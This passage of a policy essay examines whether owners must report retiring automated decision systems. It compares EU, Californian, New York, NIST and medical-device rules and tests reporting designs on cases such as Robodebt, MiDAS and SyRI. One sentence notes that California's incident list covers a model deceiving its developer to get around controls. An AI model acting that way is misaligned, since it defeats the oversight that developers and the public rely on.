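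Sources disagree about whether incident reporting was also postponed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates. The amendment postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. The bank's reading still makes more sense, because a provider can hardly report an incident with a high-risk system before the rules that define such systems apply.

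Systems already in use by the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits agency with a discriminatory system in use since 2025 could therefore retire it in July 2030 without ever having had to file a report under the Act.

Some of the worst systems might fall outside the Act, because it covers only software that "infers" its outputs. Dividing a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt did, probably doesn't qualify. MiDAS is harder to classify. The 2026 amendment lists technology types for the bodies that certify AI systems, including "expert and knowledge-based systems", so at least some software built from hand-written rules counts as AI.

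### California, New York and NIST

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states supply many of the binding rules (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to do so.

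California's list of critical incidents does not include retiring a model, so OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 without telling the state why. The list includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The death of one user after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

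NIST's guidance covers the decision to stop more fully, but it is voluntary. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites its advice that, when severe harm is happening or imminent, an organisation should safely halt development and use until it can control the danger. An organisation that did this, and had decided in advance who may switch the system off, would manage its shutdown well without having to report it to any authority.

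### Removing a medical device

A US federal rule, eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals*, requires a manufacturer or importer of medical devices to report in writing to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it removes or corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. According to the version of the rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the report is due within ten working days of the start of the removal.

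If a company finds that its drug pump sometimes delivers too large a dose and starts collecting the pumps from hospitals on 1 June, it must report this by the middle of June, even if no patient has been hurt. If it collects the same pumps because it wants to sell a newer model, it doesn't have to report. eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* counts even temporary or medically reversible harm as a health risk, along with a remote chance of serious harm.

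According to the trade magazine MD+DI, Congress introduced this duty for companies with the Safe Medical Devices Act, and the FDA published its final rule on 19 May 1997. The Act dates from 1990, so the details took about seven years to settle.

The FDA says that manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily and that it orders a recall only in rare instances. Even when a removal is voluntary, the company must report it. The FDA also requires reports of harmful events. Under eCFR's *§ 803.53*, a manufacturer has five working days to report an event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Because companies must report removals too, the FDA can also learn about problems they fixed before anyone was hurt.

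Even removals that companies need not report leave records. The section headings in Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 806* include records of corrections and removals that need not be reported, the FDA's access to those records, and public availability of the reports.

| Rule | What has to be reported | Who reports | Deadline | Does a retirement trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | A system that breaks the rules and presents a risk | Provider | Immediately | No, but the report must mention it if it was the remedy |
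| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Use that may present a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay | No, but the deployer must suspend use |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | Provider | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Large developer | 72 hours | No |
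| NIST guidance | Nothing, since it is voluntary | Nobody | None | No |
| US medical device rule | A removal or correction to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer or importer | 10 working days | Yes, if health risk was the reason |

The medical device rule puts the duty to report on manufacturers and importers, so a hospital that stops using a pump because its nurses distrust it does not have to report this under that rule. To work for automated decisions, the rule would have to cover organisations that only use a system, because they know what it did to people.

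The other change is that a report on a retired AI system would have to cover its past decisions as well as its removal. A medical pump no longer harms patients once it is withdrawn from use, but a false fraud finding stays in force after the software is gone. Frimpong similarly distinguishes AI from the physically bounded systems that aviation and medical regulators deal with.

### Three possible rules, tried on four cases

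A legislator could choose among three designs. Harm reporting would require a report when a system has harmed people, whether or not the owner stops using it, much as Article 73 does. Blanket reporting would require a report whenever an owner retires a high-stakes system, for any reason. Cause-based reporting, like the device rule, would require a report only when an owner retires a system because of risk or illegality.

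The table shows how each design would have applied to four earlier cases if the law had been in force at the time. The assumed law covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, and single functions as well as whole systems. It gives owners 15 days to report harm after learning of it and ten working days to report a retirement, in both cases to an authority independent of them.

| System and reporting owner | Harm reporting | Blanket reporting | Cause-based reporting |
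|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting tool (Amazon) | Bias against women, in 2015, but only if Amazon accepted that the rankings had affected candidates | The end of the tool, around the start of 2017, if Amazon accepted that recruiters had used it | The same, if bias was the reason; nothing, if the reason was that the tool didn't work |
| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings (Michigan's unemployment agency) | False findings, as early as spring 2014, when a judge blamed the system; more likely in 2016, after the agency's own review | The end of automatic findings, by 21 August 2015 | Probably nothing in 2015 |
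| SyRI (Dutch social affairs ministry) | A breach of the right to private life, by 20 February 2020, after the court ruling | The end of SyRI, by 19 February 2020 | The same report, citing the ruling |
| Robodebt's averaging (Department of Human Services) | False debts, as early as January 2017; by October 2019 at the latest, after the Solicitor-General's advice | The end of averaging as sufficient proof, by 3 December 2019 | The same report, stating that the method was unlawful |

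Blanket reporting would have made the most difference at Amazon. An authority could have known about the tool about 21 months before Reuters did and asked whether recruiters had acted on the rankings. In the other three cases, the owner or a court had already made the stop public, so the value of a report would have depended on what else it had to include. Michigan's agency, for example, did not publish its full count of false findings until two years after the halt. If it had been required to report how many people the system had accused and what it would do about them, it might have had to start counting in August 2015.

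Harm reporting is the only design that could have brought a warning while people were still getting false bills. The warning could have come more than a year before the halt in Michigan and almost three years before it in Australia. But the system's owner would have had to admit the harm. Michigan officials were still defending MiDAS days after the halt. Australia's Department of Social Services withheld its 2014 legal opinion from an Ombudsman who was investigating the scheme, so it seems unlikely that it would have volunteered a report in the year of that investigation.

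Reporting rules that depend on why a system was retired work worst in these cases. They work when a court has already ruled or the government's own lawyers have left no room for argument, which is when an authority needs the report least. It often takes years after a system stops to establish whether it was illegal. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled on whether claimants could seek damages over events in 2014 and 2015, but it did not decide whether the state had violated their rights.

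Both designs that depend on a retirement could miss a system that falls out of use without anyone deciding to retire it. When the government told parliament that SyRI was over, no projects had been running for some time. If the court had not ruled, the ministry might have stopped using SyRI without deciding to, and no deadline would have started. A rule could cover such cases by treating a system as retired once its owner has not used it for, say, a year.

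The ministry's fear of tipping off fraudsters would not have excused it from reporting, because the authority could have kept the risk model confidential. The flagged residents would still have known nothing unless the authority had written to them or ordered the ministry to do so.

### What Frimpong would have owners document

Frimpong has made the most detailed proposal for what an owner should do when it withdraws an AI system. He calls what a system leaves behind in an organisation "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds. The invented city that stopped scoring housing-benefit claims can illustrate all six.

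- Data debris is the tenant's old score of 9, which is still in her file.
- Procedural debris is the checklist that staff based on the program's flags and still use.
- Capability debris is the judgement that caseworkers have lost, for instance because for years they looked at the score instead of the claim.
- Accountability debris is the lack of anyone at the city who is responsible for correcting mistakes.
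- Equity debris is the harm the tenant still bears, such as her missing payments.
- Legitimacy debris is distrust of the housing office among residents, including those whom the program never scored.

Some of these are easy to confuse, so Frimpong gives a question to identify each. Procedural debris is a change in the steps, while capability debris is a change in the people. If the city restored its old procedure, the checklist would be gone, but a caseworker who had never assessed a claim without a score might still assess it badly.

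Frimpong's protocol has 13 steps, numbered from 0 to 12, and lists the evidence an auditor should find for each. In step 0 the city sets out in advance what would make it withdraw the program, and an official signs the decision when the time comes. This is meant to prevent "silent abandonment". In step 1 the city freezes what he calls the decision footprint, meaning the program's outputs, the logs and a timeline from each output to the action that followed. In steps 2 and 3 it records what the program was for and what staff actually used it for, and reviews incidents and near misses.

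In steps 4 to 7, the city looks for lasting effects. It traces whether old scores have contaminated other records, compares its written procedures from before and after, assesses whether staff need training, and examines complaints and uneven effects on different groups. Step 8 gives the tenant a way to challenge the old decision about her and seek correction or compensation. The city then names a person responsible for the remaining risks (step 9), carries out the repairs (step 10), explains publicly what went wrong and what has changed (step 11), and archives the lessons for the next purchase (step 12).

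The freeze in step 1 is probably the most valuable part, since most of the other steps need the records it saves. But it conflicts with privacy rules that require deletion. The Dutch ministry had to destroy SyRI's risk reports after two years at most, so the protocol would need a legal exception, perhaps with an outside body holding the copy. Step 6 is the hardest to carry out. The city could compare two versions of a checklist in an afternoon, but it could measure how much judgement its staff had lost only if it had tested them before buying the program.

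Nobody seems to have tried the protocol on a real retirement. Frimpong uses Amazon and the Dutch childcare scandal as illustrations, and he acknowledges that any claim about lasting effects on Amazon's recruiters is an inference. The protocol also involves a lot of paperwork for a routine replacement. An employer that changes its hiring software because the licence fee went up has no obvious need for 13 sets of documents.

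The protocol does not create a duty to report. Step 9 lists notifying a regulator as evidence "if required", and step 11 includes a public notice "where applicable". Frimpong goes further in the conclusion and asks regulators to consider a blanket requirement for withdrawal reports on high-stakes AI that affects people's rights, safety or resources.

Frimpong doubts that organisations would adopt the protocol voluntarily. Under Step 9, an organisation documents who is responsible for a failure, although it has an interest in avoiding blame. If it did this candidly, it would produce evidence that could be used to sue it, while competitors that kept quiet would not take that risk. Without legal protection, he writes, the protocol might be adopted only by organisations "with the least to hide", which need it least.

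### How owners might respond to a duty

The most serious objection to requiring organisations to report retirements is that it makes retiring a system more burdensome than continuing to use it. An agency that suspects its fraud software is unreliable could avoid the report by leaving the software running. This is a good argument against requiring only retirement reports. It is much weaker if the agency must also report harm from systems still in use, because leaving the software running would no longer avoid scrutiny.

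Experience with medical devices is mildly reassuring, since manufacturers still carry out most recalls voluntarily even though they have to report many of them. But they know that the FDA can order a recall if they refuse. EU authorities will have a comparable power over high-risk AI, because the European Commission's *Article 79* allows them to require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall. An authority that could only receive reports would put less pressure on a reluctant owner.

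Owners could also describe a retirement as an upgrade. Michigan's official called the end of automatic fraud findings "an enhancement", and OpenAI cited better replacements and low use as reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Device regulators have dealt with the same problem. RAPS, an association of regulatory affairs professionals, described the worry that a company might present the recall of a faulty product as an improvement.

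A rule for AI could face the kind of opposition the FDA met when it tried to prevent this. The FDA's draft guidance of February 2013 would have had companies report some product enhancements as well as recalls. According to Citeline's *Device Makers To FDA*, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, and several companies called for the FDA to withdraw the draft, arguing that improving a product should not trigger recall procedures. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) reported that the FDA revised the disputed recommendation in its final guidance of October 2014. In *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements*, a webinar on the guidance, the FDA official Brown emphasised that the key factor is whether the law has been violated.

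The companies had a point, because some will make fewer improvements if each one requires a report that looks like an admission of fault. But a test based on violations works poorly for automated decisions, where a court may take years to decide whether a violation occurred. Requiring owners to report the end of every high-stakes system, whether or not they have a better replacement, avoids that dispute and removes the stigma, since every owner has to file the notice.

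Owners could still avoid reporting a retirement by calling it a pause, calling the new system a version of the old one, or declaring that the old system was never high-stakes. American agencies relabelled several high-impact uses in 2026 when a deadline for safeguards arrived. To limit this, the law could count any pause longer than six months as a retirement and fix a system's category when its owner first uses it. An owner that later wanted a lower category would have to explain why to the authority.

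### Reasons that nobody writes down

A duty to report the reasons for a retirement could discourage people from recording them. The Australian departments avoided putting legal concerns on record even without such a duty, leaving one critical legal opinion in draft and marking other advice for an oral briefing. If a law attached consequences to knowing that a system was illegal, officials would have another reason not to ask whether it was legal.

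This problem is worst for cause-based reporting, because the duty to report depends on the owner's reason for retiring the system. The EU's wording helps a little. A provider must act if it "has reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, so an authority can look at the information the provider had instead of what it admits to having thought. Under the device rule, companies also keep records of removals they don't report. An AI law could likewise require the owner to record why it thought there was no risk, with a named person signing the entry.

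Frimpong's main answer is to protect those who report, as in aviation, where people can report failures without facing certain penalties for them. He wants similar protection for the freeze, the incident review and the naming of a responsible person. This could make internal records more honest, but if applied carelessly, it would also harm the people the report is supposed to help, because a claimant might be unable to use the owner's account of what went wrong.

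Robodebt's aftermath illustrates the trade-off. Compelled testimony helped expose two officials, but key admissions in it were inadmissible in a criminal court. For retired software, a reasonable compromise would protect the report and the employee who writes it, but not the underlying logs and decisions. An owner that reported on time could avoid a fine for the failure but would still have to repay the money.

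Frimpong also proposes using procurement contracts to get organisations to comply. Banks, governments and health systems could refuse to buy AI from suppliers that do not agree to the protocol. This could happen without new legislation, and it would help a city that needs a supplier's logs after the contract ends. But a procurement clause binds sellers, and in most of the earlier cases the organisation with something to hide was the user. Amazon built its tool for itself, and the Dutch and Australian governments ran their own schemes, so such a clause would have done nothing in those cases.

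### Keeping the number of reports manageable

If organisations had to report every retirement, including the many due only to cost or age, regulators might receive so many routine notices that they miss the important ones. The Commission's draft guidance limits incident reports for this reason.

For public bodies, the number of reports looks manageable if the rule covers only high-stakes systems. American federal agencies retired roughly 320 AI uses in a year, but their updates around the April 2026 deadline show only four to eight retirements of high-impact ones. One official could read that many reports in a day. The count is probably too low, given the state of the inventories, but even ten times as many would not overwhelm anyone.

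For private employers, the number of notices could be a problem. If, to use invented figures, 50,000 employers in a country used hiring software and each replaced it every four years, the authority would receive 12,500 notices a year, or about 50 every working day, nearly all of them routine. Limiting the duty to large employers would cut the number but would also exempt thousands of smaller ones that use the same faulty product.

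A better rule would vary the length of the report. For an ordinary retirement, the owner could fill in a short form with the system's name, its supplier, its start and end dates, the number of people it had assessed and how long the owner would keep the records. Software could sort these forms and flag patterns, such as 40 employers dropping the same product in one month. The authority would ask for a full account, with the incident review and a plan for past decisions, only when the form or a complaint suggested a problem. If the owner had reason to suspect discrimination or illegality, it would have to send the full account without being asked.

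This approach combines blanket and cause-based reporting, and it needs harm reporting alongside it to cover systems still in use. It would place little burden on an honest owner. It would have revealed Amazon's tool, if Amazon had conceded that the tool was in use, and it would have shown the number of Michigan's false accusations much sooner.

A duty to report would not have stopped an agency that was determined to mislead. The Australian official who deceived the Ombudsman in 2017 might have deceived another authority just as easily. But because that office had asked and received an answer, the anti-corruption commission could find nine years later that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. By contrast, an owner with no duty to report can stay silent about a retirement without lying to anyone.
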